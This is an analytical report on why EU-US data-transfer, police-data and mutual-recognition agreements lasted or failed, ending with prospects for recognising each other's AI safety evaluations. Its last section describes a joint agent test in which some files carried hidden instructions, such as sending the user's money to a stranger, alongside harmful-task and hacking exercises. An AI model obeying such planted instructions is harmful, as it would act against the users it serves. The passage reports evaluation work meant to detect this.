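An airline that flies a passenger from Lisbon to New York holds a passenger name record with her itinerary, seat number, and contact and luggage details. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required foreign airlines to give its customs service access to these records. European data protection law restricted such transfers, so airlines could not easily comply with both laws.

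In May 2004 the Commission decided that the customs service protected the records adequately, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, concluded an agreement with the United States on handing over the records. The European Parliament had a right to be consulted but no vote. It had asked the Court of Justice for an opinion on the draft, and when the Council went ahead anyway, Parliament sued.

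The European Parliament argued that the Commission had exceeded its powers, that the Council had relied on the wrong article of the EC Treaty, and that the arrangement infringed fundamental rights. In its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2006), the CJEU annulled the Commission's and the Council's decisions on the first two grounds and did not rule on the third. The Data Protection Directive did not cover data processing for public security and criminal law, so the Commission could not use it to approve transfers that served those purposes. For the same reason, the Council could not rely on its chosen article, which dealt with the EU's internal market.

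Mario Mendez explains in *Passenger Name Record Agreement* that EU law then had separate "pillars" for economic matters and for police cooperation, and that the governments had put the agreement in the wrong one. Because of this mistake in Brussels, which had nothing to do with American conduct, the first binding agreement lasted two years and four months, less than Privacy Shield.

The binding form did delay the agreement's end. Either side had to give 90 days' notice to end it, and the court accepted that the EU could not use its own law as an excuse for breaking it in the meantime. The court let the adequacy decision stand until 30 September 2006, four months after the judgment, which gave governments time to find a solution, as EDRi's *EU-US agreement on passenger data transfer annulled* (2006) reported. Companies in Privacy Shield got no such period in 2020.

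Parliament won the case but lost influence over the replacements. The Council negotiated an interim agreement in October 2006 and a longer-term one in July 2007 under the rules on police cooperation, which gave Parliament no vote. The American authorities had promised in 2004 to keep most records for three and a half years, but the 2007 agreement allowed them to keep records for fifteen years.

Parliament gained a veto over such agreements in December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty took effect. In May 2010 it postponed its vote on the 2007 agreement and asked for a replacement agreement. The Greens/EFA group called the new agreement "nothing more than a repackaging of the old agreement", because American authorities could still keep records for up to fifteen years. Parliament nevertheless approved it in April 2012 by 409 votes to 226.

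That agreement took effect on 1 July 2012 and renews automatically every seven years unless one side gives a year's notice. It renewed in 2019, and the next renewal was due in July 2026. A similar agreement with Australia also renewed automatically in 2019, and Agence Europe (2019) described it as less controversial in Parliament than the American one.

### Opinion 1/15

The court considered fundamental rights in a case about Canada. The EU and Canada signed a passenger records agreement on 25 June 2014, but the Council still needed Parliament's consent to bring it into force. Parliament instead voted 383 to 271 to refer the agreement to the Court of Justice, according to PILA's *CJEU finds data transfer agreement between Canada and the EU incompatible* (2017). Article 218(11) of the EU's founding treaty allows this for any planned agreement. If the court objects, the agreement cannot enter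 into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the EU treaties.

In Opinion 1/15 of 26 July 2017, the court held that the EU could not conclude the agreement in its existing form. The CJEU noted that it had never before ruled on whether a draft international agreement was compatible with the Charter. The court accepted that the EU could let Canada receive the records of all passengers, since this served public security. It objected to how the agreement treated them afterwards:

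- Canada could receive sensitive data, such as information revealing a passenger's religion or health, without a precise and solid justification.
- Canadian officials could use the records during a passenger's stay without approval from a court or an independent body.
- Canada could keep everyone's records for five years, including those of travellers who had left and whom nobody suspected of anything.
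- The agreement did not fully guarantee that an independent authority would supervise the handling of the records.

These are close to the objections that brought down Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. Verfassungsblog's *Data Protection, Data Transfers, and International Agreements* (2017) called the opinion the court's most significant ruling on international data protection since Schrems I. The opinion established that even a binding agreement with a friendly democracy must comply with the Charter. EU law ranks international agreements above ordinary legislation but below the Charter and the EU treaties, so the Council cannot agree with another government to do what the Charter forbids.

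Canada and the EU did not sign a replacement until 2024. Its preamble, available on EUR-Lex, refers to the opinion. The new agreement bans the processing of sensitive data and gives passengers access to their records. The European Parliament approved it by 521 votes to 90, with 45 abstentions.

The opinion also casts doubt on the 2012 agreement with the United States, which allows storage for three times as long as the Canadian one did. In January 2021 the Commission acknowledged that parts of the US agreement, including the storage period, were not fully in line with the opinion. The Commission did not end the agreement, which has lasted more than fourteen years. Its position is much like Safe Harbor's before 2013, because both governments are content with it and the Court of Justice has not ruled on its validity.

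Another agreement may soon raise the same issue. On 16 December 2025 the Council opened the way for talks with the United States on exchanging information for border checks and visa applications (Riehle, *EU Council Moves Ahead on Data Sharing for US Border Purposes*, 2026). A draft dated 16 April, which followed a negotiating round in March, has leaked (Council of the EU, *Framework Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America*, 2026). Lund and Berthélémy (2026), writing for the digital rights network EDRi, conclude that the draft fails the test of essential equivalence and breaches the Charter. Statewatch warns in *EU-US data exchange proposal in conflict with EU laws* that the agreement would set a precedent for sharing biometric data, such as fingerprints, on a large scale. Both groups campaign against such transfers, but after Opinion 1/15 negotiators have to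 answer their argument.

### Bank transfers

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks. In 2006 American newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been subpoenaing these messages from SWIFT's data centre in Virginia since 2001 to trace terrorist funding. SWIFT then decided to keep messages about payments within Europe on European servers. The subpoenas would no longer reach them, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU.

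The Council signed an interim agreement on 30 November 2009, one day before Parliament gained its veto. Parliament rejected it on 11 February 2010 by 378 votes to 196, despite lobbying by US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton. Members objected that SWIFT would send messages in bulk and that Europeans would have no adequate remedy if the Treasury misused them.

The two sides agreed on a revised version within five months, and Parliament approved it in July 2010 by 484 votes to 109. Europol, the EU's police agency, must now confirm that each American request meets the agreement's conditions before SWIFT releases any data. SWIFT still transfers data in bulk, but an EU official in Washington watches the Treasury's searches and can stop them.

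The EU-US Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. In October 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for its suspension. The Commission declined, saying it had found no breach. The agreement has renewed automatically each year since 2015 and has already outlasted Safe Harbor.

The bank agreement and the 2012 passenger agreement also share a weakness. Both state that they create no rights for private persons under American law. If the Treasury searched the Lisbon guest's payments improperly, the EU could complain to Washington, but she could not rely on the agreement before an American judge. The EU's Court of Justice objected to this kind of gap in Schrems II, and the gap can remain even when an agreement is fully binding between governments.

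### The Umbrella Agreement and the Judicial Redress Act

The 2016 Umbrella Agreement on police data was meant to close part of that gap. It sets common safeguards, including limits on use and storage, for personal data that European and American authorities exchange to prevent and prosecute crime, and it requires each side to let the other's citizens go to court. It does not itself authorise transfers.

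The Privacy Act of 1974 let only US citizens and permanent residents sue federal agencies over their records. The EU refused to sign the EU-US Umbrella Agreement until Congress changed that. Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act in February 2016, the two sides signed in June, and the European Parliament consented in December. The agreement took effect on 1 February 2017.

The Act lets citizens of countries designated by the Attorney General sue over some misuse of data that European authorities or companies sent to American law enforcement agencies. It does not cover data the NSA collects for intelligence. It also leaves out people who live in the EU but hold another nationality, although the Charter protects everyone. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, raised this problem before Parliament voted, but nobody has brought it to the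 Court of Justice.

Congress made Europeans' right to sue conditional. The Attorney General may extend it only to citizens of countries that allow commercial data transfers to the United States and whose policies on those transfers do not materially impede American national security. If the EU blocked the transfers, the Attorney General could withdraw the right.

On 25 January 2017, President Trump ordered agencies to exclude foreigners from the Privacy Act's protections as far as the law allowed. The order could not remove Europeans' right to sue, because Congress had put it into a statute, the Judicial Redress Act.

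| Agreement | Form | Consent needed in the EU | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU-US passenger records, 2004 | Agreement plus adequacy decision | Council | Court annulled both for their legal basis | Ended 2006 |
| EU-US passenger records, 2007 | Agreement | Council, later also Parliament | Parliament postponed its vote and sought new talks | Replaced 2012 |
| EU-US passenger records, 2012 | Agreement | Council and Parliament | Untested in court | Second renewal fell due July 2026 |
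| EU-Canada passenger records, 2014 | Agreement | Council and Parliament | Court found it incompatible with the Charter | Never in force |
| EU-US bank data, 2009 | Interim agreement | Council and Parliament | Parliament rejected it | Ended 2010 |
| EU-US bank data, 2010 | Agreement | Council and Parliament | Parliament called for suspension in 2013 | Renews yearly |
| Umbrella Agreement, 2016 | Agreement plus US statute | Council and Parliament | Untested in court | In force |

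Needing Parliament's approval made agreements more likely to fail at the start, but every EU-US agreement that Parliament approved has lasted. That may be because the agreements were better, because fewer people wanted to challenge them, or both.

### How an American president leaves an agreement

American law offers four ways to make a deal with another government:

- A **treaty** in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.
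- A **congressional-executive agreement** rests on a statute, which needs only simple majorities in both houses. Congress may pass it before the negotiations, as a general authorisation, or afterwards, to approve a finished text.
- A **sole executive agreement** rests on the president's own constitutional powers.
- A **non-binding arrangement**, such as a memorandum, needs no approval from Congress.

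The second and third are both executive agreements. The president can also make an executive agreement under an earlier treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

An agreement's form matters much less when a president wants to leave it. The Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties. The mainstream legal view, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* (2026), is that a president may withdraw from a Senate-approved treaty unilaterally if international law permits it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding the question.

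The Senate approved the UN climate convention without opposition in 1992, but the Paris Agreement of 2015 never went to the Senate. President Trump withdrew from both by sending a notice to the United Nations. The notice for Paris was dated 27 January 2025 and took effect a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The notice for the convention was dated 27 February 2026 and also takes effect after one year (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). The text of each agreement set the waiting period, and the Senate's vote did not extend it.

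Congress has tried to limit presidents' power to withdraw from treaties. In 2019 it required four months' notice before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military activity. The Justice Department concluded that this interfered with the president's "exclusive authority to execute treaties", according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026). In 2023 Congress also forbade presidents to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, would go further with a "mirror image" rule, under which a president would need as much approval to leave an agreement as to join it. Nevitt and Patel find the theory compelling, but no court has adopted it.

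The Justice Department concluded that a president could withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement, which Congress had approved by statute, without Congress's consent, just as with a treaty. But a president who leaves such an agreement cannot repeal the statute implementing it. A partner may therefore get more lasting protection from an ordinary law than from the Senate's approval of a treaty.

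A president can leave a non-binding arrangement without even giving notice.

### Do American treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Julian Nyarko tested whether treaties last longer than executive agreements. He examined 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. He counted an agreement as ended in the year it dropped out of *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's list. He controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and whether one party held both the White House and Congress.

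Treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements. Nyarko concluded that a treaty is a more serious promise and that presidents would lose a useful tool if they stopped using treaties.

Another of Nyarko's results complicates this reading. According to Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, “Giving the Treaty a Purpose”*, agreements that Congress approved after negotiation may have lasted about as long as treaties. Those that ended sooner tended to rest on authority Congress had given in advance. This suggests that durability is associated with lawmakers' approval of the specific deal, whether or not that approval came from two-thirds of the Senate.

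Swaine, in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, also points out that the list does not show why an agreement disappeared. The United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Other agreements, which Swaine calls "zombie pacts", stay on the list although nobody follows them. He also doubts that foreign governments care much about which legal form the United States uses. In the cases that scholars usually cite, it was often the Senate that insisted on a treaty.

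The most damaging criticism, made by Koremenos (2019) in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, is that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant their agreement to last. Governments often choose a short term when they cannot predict how a deal will work out. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement set export quotas for a limited period because Brazil wanted to keep its large share and African producers expected to grow. The parties renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. Nyarko's method would count each expiry as the end of the agreement, although the countries kept cooperating.

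Koremenos supports this with a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN's treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with uncertain conditions and to have an end date. The sample is small, but the differences were statistically significant. They suggest that part of the gap Nyarko found comes from the kinds of problem each form is used for.

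The passenger records agreements fit this criticism well. By Nyarko's measure, those from 2004, 2006 and 2007 all ended early, though airlines kept supplying the data. The commercial frameworks fit it less well, because neither Safe Harbor nor Privacy Shield had an end date and neither government chose when they ended.

Even if Nyarko's result holds, it does not cover the risk that the other side's courts find an agreement unlawful. The agreements he studied ended for American reasons, or for reasons the list does not give. His data also stop in 2012, so they do not reflect the Trump administration's announcement in January 2026 that it would leave more than 60 agreements and organisations at once.

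### The growth of non-binding arrangements

Governments increasingly avoid binding agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) is the first empirical study of non-binding agreements in American practice and covers more than 3,000 of them. The study found that they increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements, and include many of the most consequential recent agreements. American law had long required the executive to report binding agreements to Congress, but not non-binding ones.

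According to Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements*, negotiators choose a binding agreement because a breach damages a country's reputation and invites retaliation, because domestic courts may enforce it, and because it signals commitment. A non-binding agreement offers speed and secrecy, which suit governments that expect their plans to change.

Congress has made it harder to keep non-binding arrangements secret. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to report significant ones to Congress and publish most of them within 120 days. Arrangements made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Congressional Research Service found that for every arrangement published by July 2026, including one on military uses of AI, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional power over foreign affairs as its legal authority.

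Compliance has been patchy. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that the State Department reported 311 agreements and arrangements between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late. In a sample, the department missed the publication deadline about half the time. The Lawfare Institute sued the department in March 2026 for failing to disclose agreements, and on 31 August a judge let almost all of the case proceed, according to *Why We’re Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026). Disclosure matters for durability because outsiders cannot hold a government to agreements they have not read.

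### What a treaty could have done for the data frameworks

If the United States had put the 2022 limits on surveillance into a Senate-approved treaty with the EU, a president who wanted to drop them would have to give notice rather than just sign an order. The Commission would then have months to prepare. Leaving would also put the United States in open conflict with the EU over a formal promise, which a quiet amendment to an executive order might not.

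A treaty would have done less about the changes since January 2025. President Trump dismissed members of the oversight board without formally withdrawing from any agreement, and a president could undermine a treaty the same way. A treaty could not have preserved the FTC's independence either, because the Supreme Court held in Reid v. Covert (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the US Constitution. Negotiators therefore cannot promise commissioners a protection that the court says Congress may not give them. American law also ranks treaties and statutes equally, so a later Congress could override a treaty domestically by passing a new surveillance law.

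A statute like the Judicial Redress Act may be a more realistic remedy. It needs simple majorities in both houses, or 60 Senate votes if opponents filibuster, while a treaty needs up to 67 Senate votes. It gives individuals rights they can use, and a president cannot revoke it. A statute for the Data Protection Review Court would also meet Latombe's objection about the court's legal basis, subject to the constitutional doubts that Slaughter raised.

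If American law still allowed surveillance that the Charter forbids, the court could rule against a treaty in either form, as it ruled against the agreement with Canada. But Parliament could ask for that ruling before the treaty took effect, so companies would not build their transfers on an arrangement that might end overnight. They would have to wait longer for the treaty, though. The court took almost 30 months to answer Parliament's question about Canada, more than three times the gap between Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield.

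## Which agreements to accept each other's testing have worked?

EU and US regulators accept each other's testing of telecommunications equipment, medicine factories and aircraft, but an attempt to do the same for electrical goods failed. The medicines arrangement took more than twenty years to become fully operational, and European aviation regulators relied less on US testing after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

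These agreements are the closest precedents for governments that might accept each other's evaluations of AI models because, unlike adequacy decisions, they require both sides to trust each other.

### What the two sides promised in 1998

Companies that sold a product in both the EU and the US often had to prove to each side's regulators that the product was safe. The EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement, which took effect in December 1998, was supposed to end this duplication in six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and the manufacture of medicines. The U.S. State Department put two-way trade in these sectors at more than $60 billion a year.

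NIST's *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) states that neither side has to accept the other's standards. A European laboratory would test a product against American rules, and American regulators would accept the result. Each side could still choose its own level of protection, and could pull an unsafe product from sale if it told the other side within 15 days.

Every sector had its own annex, and most had a trial period in which regulators would get to know the other side's testers before relying on them. The trial lasted 18 months for boats, two years for telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility, and three years for medicines and medical devices.

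Large companies had lobbied for the agreement and trade officials pushed it through, but American regulators were less keen. *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (Nicolaidis and Shaffer, 2005) describes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, obstructed the agreement where they thought it might compromise their work.

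### Why telecommunications worked and electrical goods did not

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications equipment in the United States, had already been letting private laboratories certify new equipment since 1998. Previously only the FCC could do this. Accepting a European laboratory was therefore a fairly small step. The American telecommunications industry also wanted such agreements because they opened foreign markets.

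OSHA keeps a list of laboratories that may certify electrical equipment for American workplaces. Under the annex, European authorities would inspect European laboratories and OSHA would rely on those reviews, but each laboratory still needed OSHA's consent to join the list.

According to Nicolaidis and Shaffer, no one in the United States pressed OSHA to approve European laboratories. American manufacturers could already sell electrical goods in the EU without outside testing, while European manufacturers needed testing by an OSHA-approved laboratory to sell in America. The electrical annex therefore offered American manufacturers little except more competition, and the laboratories already on OSHA's list would have faced new rivals. By May 2002 the trade press was reporting that the EU was about to withdraw from the annex.

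The EU later asked OSHA to instead accept manufacturers' own declarations that their products were safe. OSHA refused in 2010, according to slides that the economist Jacques Pelkmans prepared for the European Parliament. The slides describe the 1998 agreement as a failure for electrical goods and machinery.

The negotiators had made the problem worse by linking the annexes. Telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility could not leave their trial periods until the two sides had accepted a representative number of laboratories under the electrical annex. This link was probably meant to stop the United States from benefiting from the annexes it liked while blocking the one it disliked, but it let one reluctant agency hold up two sectors it did not regulate. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* shows that the agreement's joint committee later amended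 the trial arrangements for both sectors and began listing laboratories.

Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015), in *Transatlantic MRAs*, judged that the agreement had succeeded in only a few sectors, which made up about a fifth of the relevant exports. They concluded that domestic regulators must be satisfied, both during and after the negotiations, that recognition will not weaken their protection of the public. They also found that companies could often get testing faster and more cheaply from equally qualified services that governments had not formally approved.

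### Medicine factories

Medicine regulators inspect factories to check that they follow good manufacturing practice, the rules on equipment, hygiene, records and quality control that keep each batch of a drug the same. Without mutual recognition, a factory in Ireland that supplies the EU and the US can expect inspections from both the Irish authority and the FDA.

The FDA had a strong reason to share this work. The number of shipments it was responsible for grew from 500,000 in 1970 to 3.7 million in 1996, and its resources did not keep up. FDA officials told Shaffer in 2001 that if they did not have to run tests in Europe, they could put more effort into products from elsewhere, such as surgical gloves from Malaysia.

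The 1998 medicines annex made recognition depend on "equivalence". Two regulatory systems were equivalent if they were comparable enough for one side's inspection reports to show whether a factory met the other side's legal requirements, even if their procedures differed. This resembles essential equivalence in data protection law, but under the annex an authority needed "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance" as well as suitable laws.

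The criteria covered, among other things:

- the power to enter factories, take samples and remove bad products from the market
- protection against conflicts of interest
- training, staffing and internal quality checks
- the depth of inspections and the completeness of reports
- follow-up when inspectors find a problem.

During the three-year trial, the two sides were supposed to exchange reports, train together and inspect factories jointly. An authority that fell short would be told specifically what to fix and could apply again. In the meantime, the FDA would accept its reports on inspections it carried out with an authority that had already passed.

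The trial should have ended in December 2001, but the annex then lay dormant for more than a decade. The FDA had to assess the authorities of fifteen countries, and that number grew to 28 by 2013 as the EU expanded. The agency had promised to do these assessments only as far as its resources allowed. The consumer group Public Citizen also distrusted such agreements because of corporate influence over their design.

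The FDA had written the annex into its own regulations in November 1998 (Federal Register, 1998), so the law was not the main obstacle. But in 2012 Congress expressly authorised the FDA to rely on foreign inspections if it found the foreign authority capable, which gave the agency firmer legal ground and a test it could apply country by country.

Work resumed in 2014. National inspectorates in the EU already audited one another, and FDA staff went along to observe these audits. They could see how a European inspectorate worked and how strictly its European peers judged it. The EU assessed the FDA in turn. Recognition then came in stages:

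- **June 2017:** The European Commission confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections at a level equivalent to the EU's.
- **November 2017:** EU authorities began relying on FDA inspections, and the FDA recognised its first group of member states.
- **Early 2019:** Poland and Slovenia brought the number of recognised states to 22, according to *EU-FDA MRA*, a trade news report.
- **June 2019:** The number reached 26, as EMA's *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections* announced. Germany, where the federal states run their own inspectorates, followed later that month.
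- **11 July 2019:** The FDA recognised Slovakia, the last of the 28.

The FDA needed five years to assess all the member states, according to Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*. The EU had only one American authority to assess.

The staged approach let regulators start saving work before every member state had qualified, but companies had to wait for one of the main benefits, an end to repeat testing. The EU kept requiring tests on each batch of medicine imported from the United States until the FDA had recognised all of them, as RAPS's *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections Adds 5 More Member States* explained. Importers in states that qualified in 2017 had to wait for Slovakia, the last to qualify. Since July 2019, batches made and tested in the United States have not needed a second test, although a qualified professional must still certify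 each one, according to Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019).

Regulators have been much clearer about how many authorities they recognised than about how much work this saved. The Belgian medicines agency, FAMHP (2019), expected both sides to avoid duplicate inspections and free up resources, but gave no number. When the last state joined, the trade report *MRA EU-USA* (2019) still left open whether the FDA's routine inspections in Europe would fall as hoped. Only a drop in repeat inspections would show that the inspectorates act on the trust shown by full recognition.

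The FDA can still inspect European factories in exceptional cases, and inspections before it approves a new drug need extra coordination. Under the 1998 text, the authority receiving an inspection report would normally endorse it, but could ask questions if the report was inconsistent or a product proved defective. It could then ask for another inspection and, if doubts remained, send its own inspectors.

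### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators had relied on one another for much longer. The EU-US aviation safety agreement, signed in June 2008, took effect on 1 May 2011. It replaced or adjusted agreements between the United States and fifteen European countries, the oldest from 1957. It formalised trust that had built up over the years, according to *Agreement between the United States of America and the European Union*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA). EASA and its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), carry out most of the work under the agreement.

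The FAA leads the certification of designs from US manufacturers such as Boeing, and EASA leads for European manufacturers such as Airbus. The other agency relies on much of that work when it decides whether to approve the aircraft. The *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* requires each side to accept the other's findings on the terms set out in the annexes. Each agency may also take part in the other's internal quality checks.

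The agreement extended this trust to companies. Both agencies let manufacturers' employees do some certification work for them. Each side recognised the other's existing system for this as equivalent and agreed to treat a company employee's finding like the agency's own. So when EASA relied on the FAA to certify a Boeing aircraft, it also relied on work by Boeing's employees.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two almost new 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both cases a sensor malfunctioned, and flight-control software that relied on it repeatedly pushed the nose down. EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did.

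EASA then refused to accept the FAA's judgement on when the aircraft could fly again. It set four conditions, according to City AM's *Boeing 737 Max*: EASA would not delegate the decision, the design needed a broader independent review, investigators had to understand the two crashes sufficiently, and pilots had to be properly trained. The FAA did not object in public. It said each government would make its own decision, according to Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings*.

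EASA spent more than 20 months reviewing the 737 MAX. It worked with Boeing and the FAA but ran its own flight tests and simulator sessions. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021. EASA's review delayed the MAX's return to Europe by about two months, because much of the work ran in parallel with the FAA's.

AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported that EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament the agreement had steadily reduced his agency's involvement in aircraft the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to The National, and he promised more independent review of American projects. The change would also apply to aircraft from Canada and Brazil. Ky had reason to sound firm, since a parliamentary committee had summoned him over reports that EASA was about to clear the MAX.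 His promise is better evidence of EASA's intentions than of how it has reviewed aircraft since.

The case is evidence both for and against mutual recognition. EASA was able to withdraw some of its trust without ending the agreement, and other aircraft kept flying under it. But it did so only after 346 people had died. Years of successful cooperation had given the agency less reason to look closely, and the agreement had made a fuller European review less likely. Nobody can know whether such a review would have caught the flaw before the first crash.

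### Withdrawing trust from one body at a time

Nicolaidis and Shaffer call reneging on a recognition agreement altogether the "nuclear option". Both the 1998 agreement and the aviation agreement offer smaller steps:

| What one side can do | 1998 agreement | Aviation agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stop accepting results from a doubtful source | Suspend one laboratory after about 20 days without agreement, or one medicines inspectorate after 30 days | Stop accepting disputed findings 30 days after giving notice |
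| End one annex | Six months' notice; the whole agreement ends unless both sides agree to keep the rest | 60 days' notice; the other annexes continue, but either side may end the agreement if they cannot agree to preserve them |
| Act at once to protect the public | Yes, but must tell the other side within 15 days | Yes, but must tell the other side within 15 days |

After the discussion period, either side can suspend a laboratory or inspectorate it doubts without the other's consent, but both must agree to reinstate it. Earlier results normally remain valid, so products the laboratory has already tested do not suddenly become illegal. Companies in Privacy Shield had no such protection when the Court of Justice struck down the whole arrangement with immediate effect.

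The 1998 agreement also lets a side suspend all or part of an annex if the other side no longer has authorities capable of carrying out the agreement. In the medicines annex, a doubt the two sides cannot resolve within 30 days leads to suspension. The European Commission can also suspend part of an adequacy decision, but it has no deadline for settling its doubts.

The rules for ending an annex were less well designed. Dropping one could end the whole agreement, so both sides had a reason to leave a failed annex in place. This may have helped the medicines annex, which survived long enough for regulators to revive it, but it also meant that an annex could remain in the agreement unused for years.

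### Did they last because no one's fundamental rights were at stake?

The agreements that worked covered a narrow technical task. The people who would rely on the results did the checking themselves, usually before recognition began, and kept the power to check again. But the agreements may instead have lasted because nobody had a good opportunity to challenge them in court.

Schrems could challenge a data framework by complaining about his own data, but a patient who received a bad batch of medicine would more naturally sue the manufacturer than challenge an agreement on inspections. The Court of Justice has had to decide whether American surveillance law is good enough for Europeans, but it has never had to decide this about the FDA's or the FAA's work.

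This cannot be the whole explanation. The electrical annex raised no question of fundamental rights, yet it failed because American companies had nothing to gain and OSHA did not want it. Aircraft safety concerns the right to life, which the Charter also protects. Two other differences from the data frameworks seem at least as important.

One reason the EU-US aviation safety agreement has lasted is that the European regulator, EASA, kept the power to ground the 737 MAX even if the FAA disagreed. By contrast, national data protection authorities could rarely stop a transfer under Safe Harbor. The public has less reason to attack an agreement when a regulator can stop a dangerous product immediately.

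The other is that the trusted government was not the source of the risk. The FDA and European inspectors both want factories to make safe medicines, and neither gains if the other misses a contaminated batch. In the data frameworks, the EU relied on the US government to protect Europeans from American intelligence agencies, which had their own reasons to want the data.

Confidence-building could not easily solve that problem. Before Safe Harbor, European data protection authorities met BBB OnLine, a private American certification scheme, to see how it checked companies. Nicolaidis and Shaffer report that this helped to reassure them. This was a version of the method that later worked for medicines, but it covered companies, not intelligence agencies. The NSA would be very unlikely to let European inspectors watch it choose its targets the way the FDA lets them watch it inspect a factory.

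## What would it take to recognise each other's AI safety evaluations?

Recognition would take comparable tests, testers both sides trust, and a legal basis for acting on a foreign result. Governments have made progress mainly on the tests. Nine countries and the EU share evaluation methods through a network of AI safety institutes, and some have tested models together, but no public agreement commits any of them to accept another's evaluation of a model.

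The choice is most pressing for the European Commission, which can evaluate models itself and fine their developers under the EU's 2024 AI Act. In the United States, companies take part in federal testing voluntarily.

### Four levels of recognition

The table lists four ways European officials could use an American safety evaluation, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network. Each requires more trust than the one above it.

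| Level | What European officials would do | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Run the same tasks with the same scoring rules themselves | Yes, through the institutes' network |
| Accepting test data | Use the American logs and scores, but decide for themselves what they mean | Only within joint exercises |
| Accepting the conclusion | Adopt the American finding that the model is or is not dangerous | No public arrangement |
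| Accepting the regulatory decision | Allow the model in Europe because American authorities allowed it | No |

Test data is evidence, and a conclusion is a judgement about that evidence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, draws a similar distinction between tests, which generate evidence about what a model does, and audits and certification, which check a claim that someone has already made. Of the 136 provisions in the survey, 90 rely on self-assessment and only 30 accept an independent third party, with some offering both. In many places, then, a foreign regulator would have only a company's own claim to recognise.

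Medicine regulators accept each other's conclusions about factories, but each still decides which drugs to approve. The highest level of recognition, accepting each other's approvals, has little meaning yet for AI models, because the US government does not license them and so has no approvals for Europe to accept.

### The joint tests

The institutes set up their network in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They also focused its work on the science of evaluation.

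The network has published three joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined what each institute did in these tests in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and found no later ones.

The third covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes adapted 158 tasks, mostly from public test sets, and translated them from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. Two models acted as agents, two others graded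 them, and human annotators checked the grades.

It was often hard to decide what counted as a pass. In one example, an agent sends someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. An agent that completes this task passes if the testers consider the task harmless and fails if they consider it harmful. Two institutes could therefore record opposite results for the same behaviour. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before testing starts.

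Britain led the part on cybersecurity. British, Australian and EU staff ran two open-source models on two sets of hacking exercises, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). They agreed on a baseline, with ten attempts at each task and the same tools and limits, and then varied one setting at a time. They found that:

- The choice of test set mattered most. In one comparison, the stronger model solved about two-thirds of the InterCode tasks and a tenth of those in Cybench.
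- Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools made no significant difference.
- Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, clearly hurt one model and not the other.
- Faults in the tests caused some failures. One InterCode task gave the wrong name for a file, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

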